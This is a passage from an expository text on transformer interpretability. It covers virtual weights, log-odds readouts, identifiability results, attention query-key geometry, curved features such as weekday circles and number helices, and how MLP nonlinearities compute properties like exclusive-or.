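Elhage and colleagues call the product W_in W_out the virtual weights between the two layers. Each entry is the dot product of one reading vector in the later layer with one vector that the earlier layer writes. For example, a neuron that writes along (2, 1, 0) has a virtual weight of 2 − 1 = 1 to the reading vector (1, −1, 3). Its virtual weight to the reading vector (1, −2, 5) is zero, so it has no direct effect on what is read there, however strongly it fires. Normalisation rescales these effects from text to text but doesn't change their ratios at a given position. Layers in between may also read the neuron's output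 and write something in response, but virtual weights don't include these indirect effects.

A layer's output stays in the stream until another layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this removal. Some MLP neurons had input and output weights that pointed in nearly opposite directions. Some heads attended mainly to their own position and had a W_O W_V matrix with large negative eigenvalues, so they read certain directions and wrote back the negative. This kind of removal suits linear codes. A head can delete the packed number t as a whole by subtracting it, but it can't delete p and leave q, because the amount to subtract, ⌊4p⌋/4, is not a linear function of t.

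The simplest virtual weights run from the token embedding, W_E, to the unembedding, W_U. In a model with no layers, the product W_U W_E is the whole computation, and at best it approximates how often each token follows each other token. In larger models the same product still helps predict pairs that general rules of grammar don't cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding one layer of attention, without MLPs, adds a term W_U W_O W_V W_E for each head. This term has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and its entries give how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. The only nonlinear steps before the logits in such a model are those that set the attention weights.

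### Logits and log-odds

Let u_k be the row of the unembedding for token k, and let x now be the final stream vector after normalisation. The logit of token k is the dot product u_k · x, and the softmax turns logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(u_k · x) / Σ_m exp(u_m · x)

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

log(p_a / p_b) = (u_a − u_b) · x

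The left side is the log-odds of token a against token b, and the right side is the dot product of x with a fixed vector, u_a − u_b. If u_a − u_b = (1, −1) and x = (3, 1), the log-odds are 2, so the model assigns token a about 7.4 times the probability of token b.

Any property of a text that is a preference between two tokens can therefore be read linearly at the last layer. This follows from how the model's probabilities are defined and requires no assumption about what the network needs. For example, if a prompt ends by asking whether the text above is French, projecting onto the difference between the rows for "yes" and "no" gives the model's answer. Most features have effects spread across more tokens. In the middle of a French sentence, "French" changes the odds of thousands of tokens at once, and the formula alone doesn't guarantee a single direction for it.

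*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) works out when such a direction exists among the unembedding rows. The differences u_king − u_queen and u_man − u_woman are parallel, within the part of the space that affects the output, exactly when the log-odds of "king" against "queen" are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of "man" against "woman" in every context. Parallel directions at the last layer therefore reflect a regularity in the model's predictions, which presumably comes from its training text. The regularity need not be meaningful, since four random strings of characters could also have parallel differences if their log-odds happened to be proportional in every context.

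### What a linear output layer fixes

Identifiability theory studies how much the internal representations of two networks can differ when the networks make the same predictions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, at the last layer of models with a linear unembedding, these representations can differ only by an invertible linear map.

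The proof takes a few lines. Suppose two models, one of them marked with a prime, give every token the same probability in every context c. Their log-odds must then agree for every pair of tokens:

(u′_a − u′_b) · x′(c) = (u_a − u_b) · x(c)

If the last-layer vectors have d dimensions, choose d pairs of tokens and make their difference vectors the columns of two matrices, L′ for the first model and L for the second. The d equations become L′ᵀ x′(c) = Lᵀ x(c). If both matrices are invertible, one can solve for x′:

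x′(c) = M x(c), where M = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ

The matrix M does not depend on the context. The invertibility requirement, called the diversity condition, needs at least d + 1 tokens whose vectors don't all lie in a smaller flat subspace. Language models have plenty of tokens; GPT-2 has about 50,000 and at most a couple of thousand dimensions.

Bending a straight feature into a curve at the last layer, or straightening a curved one, would change the model's predictions. If w reads a feature in one model, (M⁻¹)ᵀ w reads it in the other. Angles and lengths can change without affecting the predictions, because M can stretch and shear the space. Roeder and colleagues illustrated the theorem with two small word-prediction models with two-dimensional representations. The two sets of points looked different, but a fitted linear map carried one close to the other.

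*All or None* extends the result to models of different widths and drops the diversity condition. Suppose the last-layer vectors fill three dimensions but all differences between unembedding rows lie in a plane. The component of x perpendicular to that plane then doesn't affect any probability, so a model could distort it in any way. Marconato and colleagues proved that two models make the same predictions exactly when the parts of their representations that affect the output are related by an invertible linear map.

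They used this to show that if a model has certain linear properties, every model with the same predictions has them too. One such property concerns adding a question, such as "Is the text written in English?", to the end of a text. A model has the property if the answer-relevant part of its vector after the question is a linear function, plus a constant, of its vector before the question. A linear probe on the vector before the question can then predict the model's answer.

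This would explain why linear properties are so common across models but not where they come from, as Marconato and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem holds equally for a model with a curved feature at its last layer and one with a straight feature. They also point out that researchers routinely see parallel vectors in plots of whole representations, where unused components could have hidden the pattern. The theorem doesn't predict this, so something else, perhaps the training algorithm or the choice of width, seems to keep those components small.

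Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) address the origin of linear structure in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their mathematical model, yes-or-no concepts such as gender underlie both contexts and next tokens. If the network's log-odds for a concept are the same in every context that leaves the concept open, then the vectors of tokens that differ only in that concept have parallel differences, again within a subspace. They also argue that gradient descent favours parallel differences even when this condition fails. They conclude that linear structure does not depend on architecture. However, their model assumes a linear reader, because it computes probabilities from dot products with unembedding vectors. The conclusion therefore covers only the parts of the network before the unembedding.

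All these results that compare two models require their predictions to match exactly, and the predictions of trained models never do. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that two models can make nearly the same predictions even when no linear map relates their representations. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In their construction, the first model's representations form clusters, one around each token's unembedding vector. The second model has the same clusters and vectors in a different arrangement, which no linear map can undo. As the unembedding vectors get longer, both models become nearly certain of the same token in each context, so the divergence goes to zero, but the two sets of representations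 stay as different as before.

The theorem doesn't carry over because it relies on the log-odds of every pair of tokens, and the divergence gives almost no weight to pairs of very unlikely ones. Nielsen and colleagues defined another distance that takes unlikely tokens into account, and proved that models close by that measure have similar representations. They also found the problem in practice, where some image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. Language is less extreme because several next tokens are usually plausible, but most of the vocabulary is still very unlikely in any context.

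### Below the last layer

Lee and colleagues object that researchers cite such proofs to support claims about layers to which the proofs do not apply. The formula for the probabilities contains only the vector just before the unembedding and represents everything earlier as one arbitrary function.

The identifiability proof doesn't extend to the middle layers, even though the residual stream is additive and the unembedding reads each layer's output directly through virtual weights. The predictions depend only on the sum of these outputs, so if a middle layer adds a curved distortion, a later layer can subtract it and leave the predictions unchanged. Value vectors give the middle layers linear readers of their own, but we can't tell from any output what a value vector must contain, so the proof doesn't apply there either.

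Researchers can still test whether the unembedding's reading vectors work earlier in the network. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the stream at an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tried it on 12 short tasks, such as naming a country's capital or the first letter of a word, in six models. These were base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of the 72 combinations of model and task, Nadaf also computed a function vector, the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without any. Adding this vector to the stream often gets a model to do the task without examples.

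Nadaf counted a case as decodable if the ten highest-scoring tokens included the right answer for more than 10 per cent of inputs at the best layer. Where the logit lens failed, Nadaf tried a tuned lens, which corrects the activation before applying the unembedding, and an MLP probe, a small neural network trained to find the answer.

| Simplest decoder that worked | Cases |
|---|---|
| Logit lens (the model's own unembedding) | 61 |
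| Tuned lens | 1 |
| MLP probe | 5 |
| None | 5 |

The 61 cases are less impressive than they look, because the threshold was low and answers generally became readable only in about the last third of the network. The exceptions are also weaker evidence against linear accessibility than they look. Nadaf takes the five MLP-only cases to mean that the models encoded the answers nonlinearly. But the tuned lens in this study could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so it could not correct for a rotation, and the series did not include an ordinary linear probe, which would have learned its own direction. In the clearest of these cases, the first-letter task on the instruction-tuned Gemma, the MLP probe scored 91 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the logit lens and 35 per cent for a control probe trained on shuffled answers. The model evidently did encode the letter, but a linear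 probe might have found it too.

Three of the five cases where every decoder failed involve the colours of objects. The MLP probe included the right colour in its top ten more than 80 per cent of the time, but the test was uninformative for these cases because there are so few colours to guess from that the control did at least as well.

A difference in scoring may also explain part of the gap between steering and decoding. Nadaf scored most steering tasks by looking for the answer anywhere in the first few generated tokens, but scored the lens on the next token alone. At the last layer the logit lens is the model's normal output step, so a correctly steered model should have the answer near the top there. Yet on the base Llama model, steering produced the right capital for up to 88 per cent of countries, while the lens, applied after steering, found it for at most 8 per cent.

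Function vectors often worked best when Nadaf added them in early layers, long before the lens could decode any answer. Passing the vectors through the unembedding gave mostly meaningless fragments of words, even for tasks where steering succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. This would be expected if the vectors act on components in the layers between, whose reading vectors need not resemble those of the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 that, in wide models, token embeddings and unembeddings are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for other layers to use for such signals.

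## Queries, keys and curved features

The network computes each value vector and each logit from the stream vector at a single position. An attention score depends on two positions. Before the softmax, the score that position i gives to position j is

s_ij = q_i · k_j = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

Models also divide this by the square root of the head's dimension, a constant that one can absorb into W_Q. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that queries and keys affect attention only through the product M = W_Qᵀ W_K, so one can describe where a head attends without mentioning either. (In most current models a further rotation makes M depend on the distance between the two positions, but for any given distance M is a fixed matrix.)

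If x_j is fixed, the score is the dot product of x_i with M x_j, so it is linear in x_i. It is also linear in x_j if x_i is fixed, which makes it bilinear. But it is not linear in the two vectors together, because doubling both quadruples the score, leaving normalisation aside.

This complicates the argument for linear accessibility, which relies on a reader having the same reading vector in every text. Fixed reading vectors produce the entries of q_i and k_j, but the vector that turns x_i into a score, M x_j, depends on the text at position j.

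### A sum over pairs of features

Suppose again that the stream at each position is a sum of representation vectors, x_i = Σ_f z_f(i) a_f. Then

s_ij = Σ_f Σ_g z_f(i) z_g(j) G_fg, where G_fg = (W_Q a_f) · (W_K a_g)

G_fg is the amount that feature f at position i and feature g at position j together add to the score when both have the value 1. If G is 2 for "verb" at i and "noun" at j, this pair adds 2 to the score when a verb attends to a noun, and nothing when a verb attends to another verb.

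*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights instead of the activations. It writes W_Q and W_K as sums of rank-one pieces, each of which takes one dot product with the stream and writes the result along one vector in query or key space. The score is then a sum over pairs of pieces, where each term is the product of a linear reading at position i, a linear reading at position j and a constant. So the head reads everything linearly but computes a sum of products from the readings.

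Like W_O W_V, M has rank at most the head's dimension, which is 64 in many models. With 10,000 features, G has 100 million entries, but the head determines all of them from 64 query numbers and 64 key numbers per feature, so it cannot set them independently. For a head to match each feature only with itself, G would have to be the identity matrix, whose rank equals the number of features. A 64-dimensional head can do this exactly for at most 64 features.

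If T is any invertible matrix acting on those 64 dimensions, replacing q with Tq and k with (Tᵀ)⁻¹k leaves every score unchanged, so a single entry of a query need not mean anything by itself. The head only has to give the features at the two positions coordinates in a shared subspace, arranged so that the right pairs have large dot products. A feature may take up one or several dimensions of that subspace.

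In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single attention heads to pick one of 16 vectors, using a "selector" vector that shared two hidden variables with the right one. Each variable was a list of several independent numbers. The selector and the candidates encoded the variables through different random matrices, so the same variable had unrelated directions in each. In most settings the trained heads reached 99 per cent accuracy. The two encodings of a variable lined up in the head's query and key spaces. Swapping two candidates' coordinates in the recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one to the other, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect.

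G was close to diagonal, with each coordinate matched to itself, when the variables had no more dimensions in total than the head. Off-diagonal entries, a form of superposition inside the head, appeared when the variables had more. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes this tolerable, because the right candidate only needs to score clearly higher than the others.

### Finding a matching value

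An attention head often has to find the position whose value equals its own, or differs from it by a fixed amount. Suppose the residual stream stores a value z as a single number along one direction. The score is then a constant times z_i z_j, possibly plus terms linear in z_i or z_j. For a given z_i, this is a straight line in z_j, so no choice of weights can make the score peak between the largest and smallest available values. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, give this as one reason why a model would store a count in more than one dimension.

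The parabola (z, z²) solves the problem. Let the key be (z_j, z_j²) and the query (2z_i, −1), where the −1 comes from a bias or a constant coordinate of the stream. The score is

2 z_i z_j − z_j² = z_i² − (z_i − z_j)²

which is highest when z_j equals z_i. For z_i = 3:

| z_j | Score with a straight code, 3z_j | Score with a parabola, 6z_j − z_j² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
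| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 |

A parabola gets long quickly, however, and normalisation removes length. A circle keeps all values at the same length. Suppose each position stores an angle θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), and the key matrix also rotates the pair by a fixed angle δ. The score is then

cos θ_i cos(θ_j + δ) + sin θ_i sin(θ_j + δ) = cos(θ_i − θ_j − δ)

The attention score depends only on the difference between the angles θ_i and θ_j, and it peaks where θ_j = θ_i − δ. The head therefore attends most to the same value when δ = 0, and otherwise to the value a fixed step away, whatever the starting point.

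The seven days of the week, evenly spaced on a circle, are about 51.4 degrees apart. The score is 1 for the target day, 0.62 for each neighbour, −0.22 for the days two steps away and −0.90 for the two furthest. If the head multiplies these scores by 10 and each day appears once, the softmax gives the target about 96 per cent of the attention. The circle takes up two of the head's dimensions, whereas seven mutually perpendicular directions would take up seven.

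A component that reads only one position can also isolate a day. Projecting the circle onto the direction of Tuesday gives the same four numbers, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Tuesday from the rest. But "is it Tuesday?" is not linearly accessible in the strict sense, which requires the dot product itself to be near 1 for Tuesday and near 0 for every other day. Even with a constant added, the least-squares fit gives 0.43 for Tuesday and 0.32 for both Monday and Wednesday. The strictly accessible quantities are cos θ and sin θ.

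The margin between an exact match and its neighbours shrinks as more values are placed on the circle. Twelve months are 30 degrees apart, and neighbours score 0.87. With 150 values, neighbours score 0.999, and even slight noise would hide the difference.

### Counting characters in a line

The 150 values come from the clearest measured case of a head that works this way. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, continues text with a fixed line width, it has to predict where each line ends. It must infer the width from the earlier lines, and it receives tokens rather than characters. Gurnee and colleagues studied how the model counts characters, using prose broken into lines with maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks with high probability.

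When the stream vectors were averaged for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe on the stream after the first layer still recovered the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), which alone would suggest that the count lies along a line. Erasing the six dimensions seriously damaged only the model's predictions of line breaks. Within those dimensions, replacing the average vector for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

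The width of the previous line lies on a second curve, at the newline token. The two curves are poorly aligned in the stream, where the probe directions for a count and for the equal width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues then passed the count directions through one head's query matrix and the width directions through its key matrix. The best cosine rose to nearly 1, and each count lined up with a width slightly larger than itself. This is the rotation δ from the formula above, in more dimensions. The head attends strongly to the newline when the current line is almost full, whatever the line width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

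One head is not enough, because its output is similar with 5 characters left and with 17 left. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their summed output distinguishes all the distances that matter. The geometry is simpler at the end of the network, where the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature. A plane separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

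Gurnee and colleagues also give a reason for the curve that is unrelated to matching. Representing 150 distinguishable counts along a single direction would need very long vectors, and normalisation would bring the counts close together again. A curve that ripples through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart using vectors of similar length. The case fits the argument about queries and keys well, but it doesn't show that matching alone produced the curvature.

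### Days of the week and months of the year

The best-known curved features are the circles that represent the days of the week and the months of the year, each in calendar order. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found both circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping sparse autoencoder features with similar directions and looking at the shape of each group.

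They then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have the circles and still be bad at calculating with them. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the activation at the day or month to the point (cos θ, sin θ). They then moved that point to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

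The map in this experiment is a pair of linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine. The experiment therefore confirms that both coordinates can be read linearly, and that later layers use the information in the plane those coordinates define.

Engels and colleagues also found that phrases like "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused similar shifts. Moving a weekday's activation up to halfway along the circle to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the plane of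 the circle, along the direction in which early and late prompts differ, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

In their experiments the circle behaved like seven separate states. When they moved an early-layer activation around it at constant speed, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation stayed close to one day's direction and moved towards the centre, rather than landing between the two. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the context shifted all seven days together, and once Gupta and colleagues had subtracted this common shift, the activations fell into seven clusters with little between them. They acknowledge that part of the step pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, and that low sensitivity is not a fully reliable sign that an activation is natural. Even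 so, the model doesn't seem to have the continuous band of time that Olah imagined in 2024, at least not on this circle.

A model can represent months on a circle without adding months by going round it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. At layer 18 the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later does it convert 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from this prompt into an ordinary addition prompt, the model answered "14", not "February" or "2". Probes could not reliably find the circle for the answer at the last position until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18. This is compatible with the result of Engels and colleagues, who intervened mostly on the input month. The circle records which month the prompt mentions, and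 the model translates that month into another format before calculating.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers from 0 to 99. They described the activation at a number a as a fixed matrix applied to nine functions: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first function increases steadily while the others go round in circles, so the activations follow a curve that is a kind of helix. The position on the circle with period 10, for instance, gives the last digit.

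To test the description, they ran GPT-J on a sum, replaced the activation at the first number with the one the helix predicts for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 using the real activation for the different number and 6.13 using the nine most important principal components. A nine-term curve of the form (a, a², a³, …) raised it by only 3.09. The helix did worse than principal components on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture all of the model's representation of numbers.

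Attention moves these helices between positions, as expected if value vectors are linear. Eleven of the 20 most important heads in GPT-J mainly copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position, where MLP layers build the helix for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but could not isolate this step. An attention score contains such products, but it is a single number that sets how much a head copies from a position, so the head cannot directly write the product to the stream as a new coordinate.

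Feucht and colleagues found that helix coordinates with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 are also used in the calendar tasks. They trained probes for these coordinates on plain addition and used the probes to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, but they had to apply the change at ten times its natural strength.

### Why the features curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue that linear readers can lead to curved features. If a value z is encoded along a straight line, a dot product can return only multiples of z. If the activation contains z, z² and z³ as separate coordinates, a dot product can return any cubic polynomial in z, and different readers can pick different ones. Because layers begin with linear operations, Modell et al. propose as a working hypothesis that networks arrange features so that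 linear operations can compute as much as possible. A feature arranged this way follows a curve through more dimensions than it seems to require. On this view, linear readers favour curved features whenever they need more than one function of the same value.

Their paper does not directly test that hypothesis. They prove instead that if the cosine similarity between two nearby points depends only on how far apart their values are, then length along the curve is proportional to distance between the values. For dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model, the correlation between the two was 0.97. For years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, the years were in almost perfect order along the curve, but the distances did not fit until Modell and colleagues measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. The correlation was then 0.99. The adjustment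 makes sense, since recent years probably matter more in web text, but they introduced it after the unadjusted distances had failed to fit.

Another explanation is that the circles come from patterns in the training data. In March 2026, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reported circles in a network whose features were one-dimensional by design. The network was a small autoencoder trained to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. Each word was a yes-or-no feature with its own representation vector. The vectors for the twelve months still formed a circle when plotted along their two main directions, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. When two words tend to occur together, overlap between their vectors does little harm and can help, as when "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas".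 A purely linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

As the compressed vector got wider, the months' vectors became perpendicular to one another and no longer formed an ordered circle. Roman numerals kept their order at larger widths. A circle in a plot can therefore be a by-product of compressing ordinary linear features whose directions overlap in a regular way. The seven separate weekday states that Gupta and colleagues found fit this description fairly well.

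Correlations in the data don't explain every curved feature. The same paper reports on small networks trained on modular addition and on the relative positions of American cities, using data in which no pair of inputs was correlated. The networks still produced a circle for addition and a map for the cities. On modular addition, accuracy was 94 per cent when only the dimensions with the sines and cosines were kept, and 3 per cent when only those dimensions were removed. The same tests on the dimensions with the city coordinates gave 93 and 22 per cent. In these networks the task produced the shape, because the network calculates with those values.

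Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, strengthen the explanation from data with a proof. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, and they prove that this symmetry produces circles in word embedding models. The circle remains even after they remove every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable that underlies the statistics, such as the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths in learned embeddings of musical chords.

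This explanation is more compatible with the one based on linear readers than it seems. Standard word embedding models predict how often words occur together from dot products between their vectors, so they also have a bilinear readout. A circle is the simplest arrangement in which the dot product of the vectors for two months depends only on the interval between the months. The text determines which words should have similar vectors, and the readout makes the dot product the measure of similarity.

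### Whether curved features are counterexamples

The survey by Lee and colleagues lists the helix, the circles described by Engels and colleagues, and the curves described by Modell and colleagues as counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. They mean the strong version, in which every feature has a single direction. At least the helix and the character counts are counterexamples to that version, because no single direction captures what the model uses.

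Engels and colleagues call the circles "linear" in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. On this view, the activation is still a sum, but each feature contributes a vector from its own small subspace rather than a multiple of one fixed vector. In the invariant-subspace theorem of Saurez and colleagues, a single direction is likewise a special case.

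Allowing multi-dimensional features could go too far, since a single feature with as many dimensions as the residual stream would fit any activation. Engels and colleagues therefore count a multi-dimensional feature as genuine only if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. The circle of weekdays is a borderline case. If the weekdays are seven separate points, a straight line through any two of them splits off a lower-dimensional part, so the circle would fail the strict definition. They use a graded version of the test, which the weekdays pass comfortably, but note that a continuous circle would have scored better.

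Curved features are consistent with the argument from readers, because a dot product still returns each coordinate of the circles and the helix. For queries and keys, the argument gives a reason to expect curvature, because a head cannot match intermediate values that lie on a straight line. It is much less certain how much of the observed curvature has this cause. Gurnee and colleagues identified heads that rotate one curve onto another, but none of the weekday and month studies described here identified a head that does the same for days. The statistics of text might be enough to explain those circles.

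A more serious challenge would be a feature that a component uses immediately even though no fixed set of dot products recovers its coordinates. The survey mentions one candidate, from recurrent networks, some of which store a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion. If the layers are centred on the origin, the position depends on the length of the vector, which no single dot product can measure. In a transformer, normalisation would erase this code unless other parts of the vector provided a fixed length to compare it with.

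## MLP input weights and the nonlinearity behind them

The input weights of an MLP layer take dot products with the residual stream, like every other reader, but each result goes straight into a nonlinear function. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that MLPs hold roughly two-thirds of the parameters in each GPT-2 layer, so a gap in the argument here affects much of the network.

### One neuron

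A neuron with input weights w, bias β and output vector v adds

σ(w · x + β) v

to the stream, where σ is the activation function. Summing over all neurons and adding a constant vector gives W_out σ(W_in x + b) + b_out, the standard form in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The simplest activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a ReLU neuron has the "cat" reading vector from the earlier example, (1, −1), and a bias of −1. On the activation (5, 3) the dot product is 2, the bias lowers it to 1, and the neuron adds v to the stream. If the cat value is below 1, it adds nothing.

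The neuron's output depends on x only through the number w · x, whatever the activation function. Two stream vectors that differ only at right angles to w produce the same output. If the output has to rise steadily with some feature z, then w · x has to rise with z too, in every context. The 2022 argument holds for a single neuron of this kind.

A neuron that works as a switch needs less. The cases where it should fire only have to lie above a threshold, and all the others below it. On the circle of weekdays, for example, "is it Tuesday?" is not linearly accessible in the strict sense, because other days score up to 0.62 against Tuesday's 1. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.63 outputs 0.37 on Tuesday and exactly zero on the other six days. With a suitably scaled output vector, the feature is linearly accessible after the layer, at the cost of one neuron. (A threshold can remove small amounts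 of interference in the same way, which matters once many features share few dimensions.)

Real neurons may often act like switches. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) found that neurons in GPT-2 Small are nearly binary, and that polynomials of degree 2 to 7 could not fit the nonlinear part of what its MLPs compute. The need for a nonlinear step also varied with the text. Removing the MLP raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 10.1 per cent on tokens where a set of neurons agreed and by 43.3 per cent where they disagreed. GPT-2 Small is old and tiny, so the figures may not hold for newer, larger models. But if large models have many such switches, their input weights require features to be linearly separable more often than they require exact values.

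### Exclusive-or

No single neuron can compute certain properties, whatever its threshold. One example is the exclusive-or of two yes-or-no features, which is 1 when exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits Minsky and Papert with observing that no linear classifier can compute exclusive-or.

The proof is short. Any linear reading, with or without a constant, has the form r(a, b) = αa + βb + c, and therefore

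r(0, 0) + r(1, 1) = r(1, 0) + r(0, 1)

because both sides equal α + β + 2c. For exclusive-or, the left side should be 0 and the right side 2. A threshold doesn't help, since both readings on the left would have to be below it and both on the right above it.

Two ReLU neurons are enough:

a xor b = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
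| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If w_a and w_b are reading vectors for the two features, both neurons have the same input weights, w_a + w_b. They differ only in their biases, 0 and −1, and in their output vectors, v and −2v. So the layer computes only one distinct dot product, which gives a + b, and the nonlinearity comes from the activation functions.

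A transformer needs only the second neuron to make the exclusive-or linearly readable. The neuron outputs 1 only when both features are present, and a + b stays in the residual stream because the layer only adds to it. Suppose that a vector u reads only the neuron's output, and that w_a and w_b are perpendicular to the direction the neuron writes in. A later component can then read the exclusive-or with the single vector w_a + w_b − 2u.

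Both a and b must be linearly accessible before the layer, but their exclusive-or need not be, because the layer can compute it. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, found this pattern in a network trained to predict the next state of a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is the exclusive-or of its current value and its two neighbours' values, which is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. Three neurons can compute this from the sum s of the three values as ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2).

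Gray's transformer had two layers and a 64-dimensional stream. Attention has to bring the neighbours' values to a cell's position before an MLP can combine them. After the first layer, linear probes could partly read those values, but their accuracy on the exclusive-or was at chance. It rose to 98.4 per cent after the second layer. The network's output weights are linear, so the exclusive-or had to be linearly readable by the end, and the probes could read it only there. This is a small network on an artificial task, but the pattern is what we would expect from the argument from readers, given its premise about timing.

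*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) considers logical circuits, possibly many steps deep, whose inputs are yes-or-no features that the network stores linearly, with few active at once. It proves that a single layer of ReLU neurons can make all m outputs of such a circuit linearly readable, within a small error, and that the number of neurons needed grows only about as fast as the square root of m. A network could therefore leave a very large number of useful properties out of the residual stream and compute them one layer before it needs them. However, the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may never find them.

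### Layers that multiply

Many current models, including Llama 3, use gated MLPs. A gated neuron takes two dot products with the stream, passes one of them through the activation function, and multiplies the results:

(w · x + b) σ(g · x + c)

In the common SwiGLU version, σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). The output is close to the product (w · x)(g · x) when g · x is large and positive and the biases are zero. It is close to zero when g · x is strongly negative.

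In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found that gated MLPs perform competitively without any activation function. Each neuron in these MLPs is exactly a product of two linear readings. If w reads a and g reads b, and each feature is either 0 or 1, the product ab is 1 only when both features are present, and a + b − 2ab is their exclusive-or.

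Every output of such a layer is a quadratic function of the stream, xᵀAx for some symmetric matrix A (leaving out the biases). *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) gives the standard way to take it apart:

xᵀAx = λ₁ (v₁ · x)² + λ₂ (v₂ · x)² + …

where the v's are the eigenvectors of A and the λ's its eigenvalues. The product ab, for example, equals ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². All the reading is still linear, since each term begins with a dot product. But the layer can output properties that no dot product gives.

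Two gated neurons can compute r² = x₁² + x₂², the square of the distance r from the centre of a plane. In the onion-like code that Lee and colleagues list as a counterexample, r would give a token's position. Two gated neurons can also compute cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, the identity that Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected GPT-J uses for addition. GPT-J's MLPs are not gated, so they could only approximate the products.

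A gated MLP writes each neuron's product into the residual stream as a new value with its own output vector, which attention does not do with the products in its scores.

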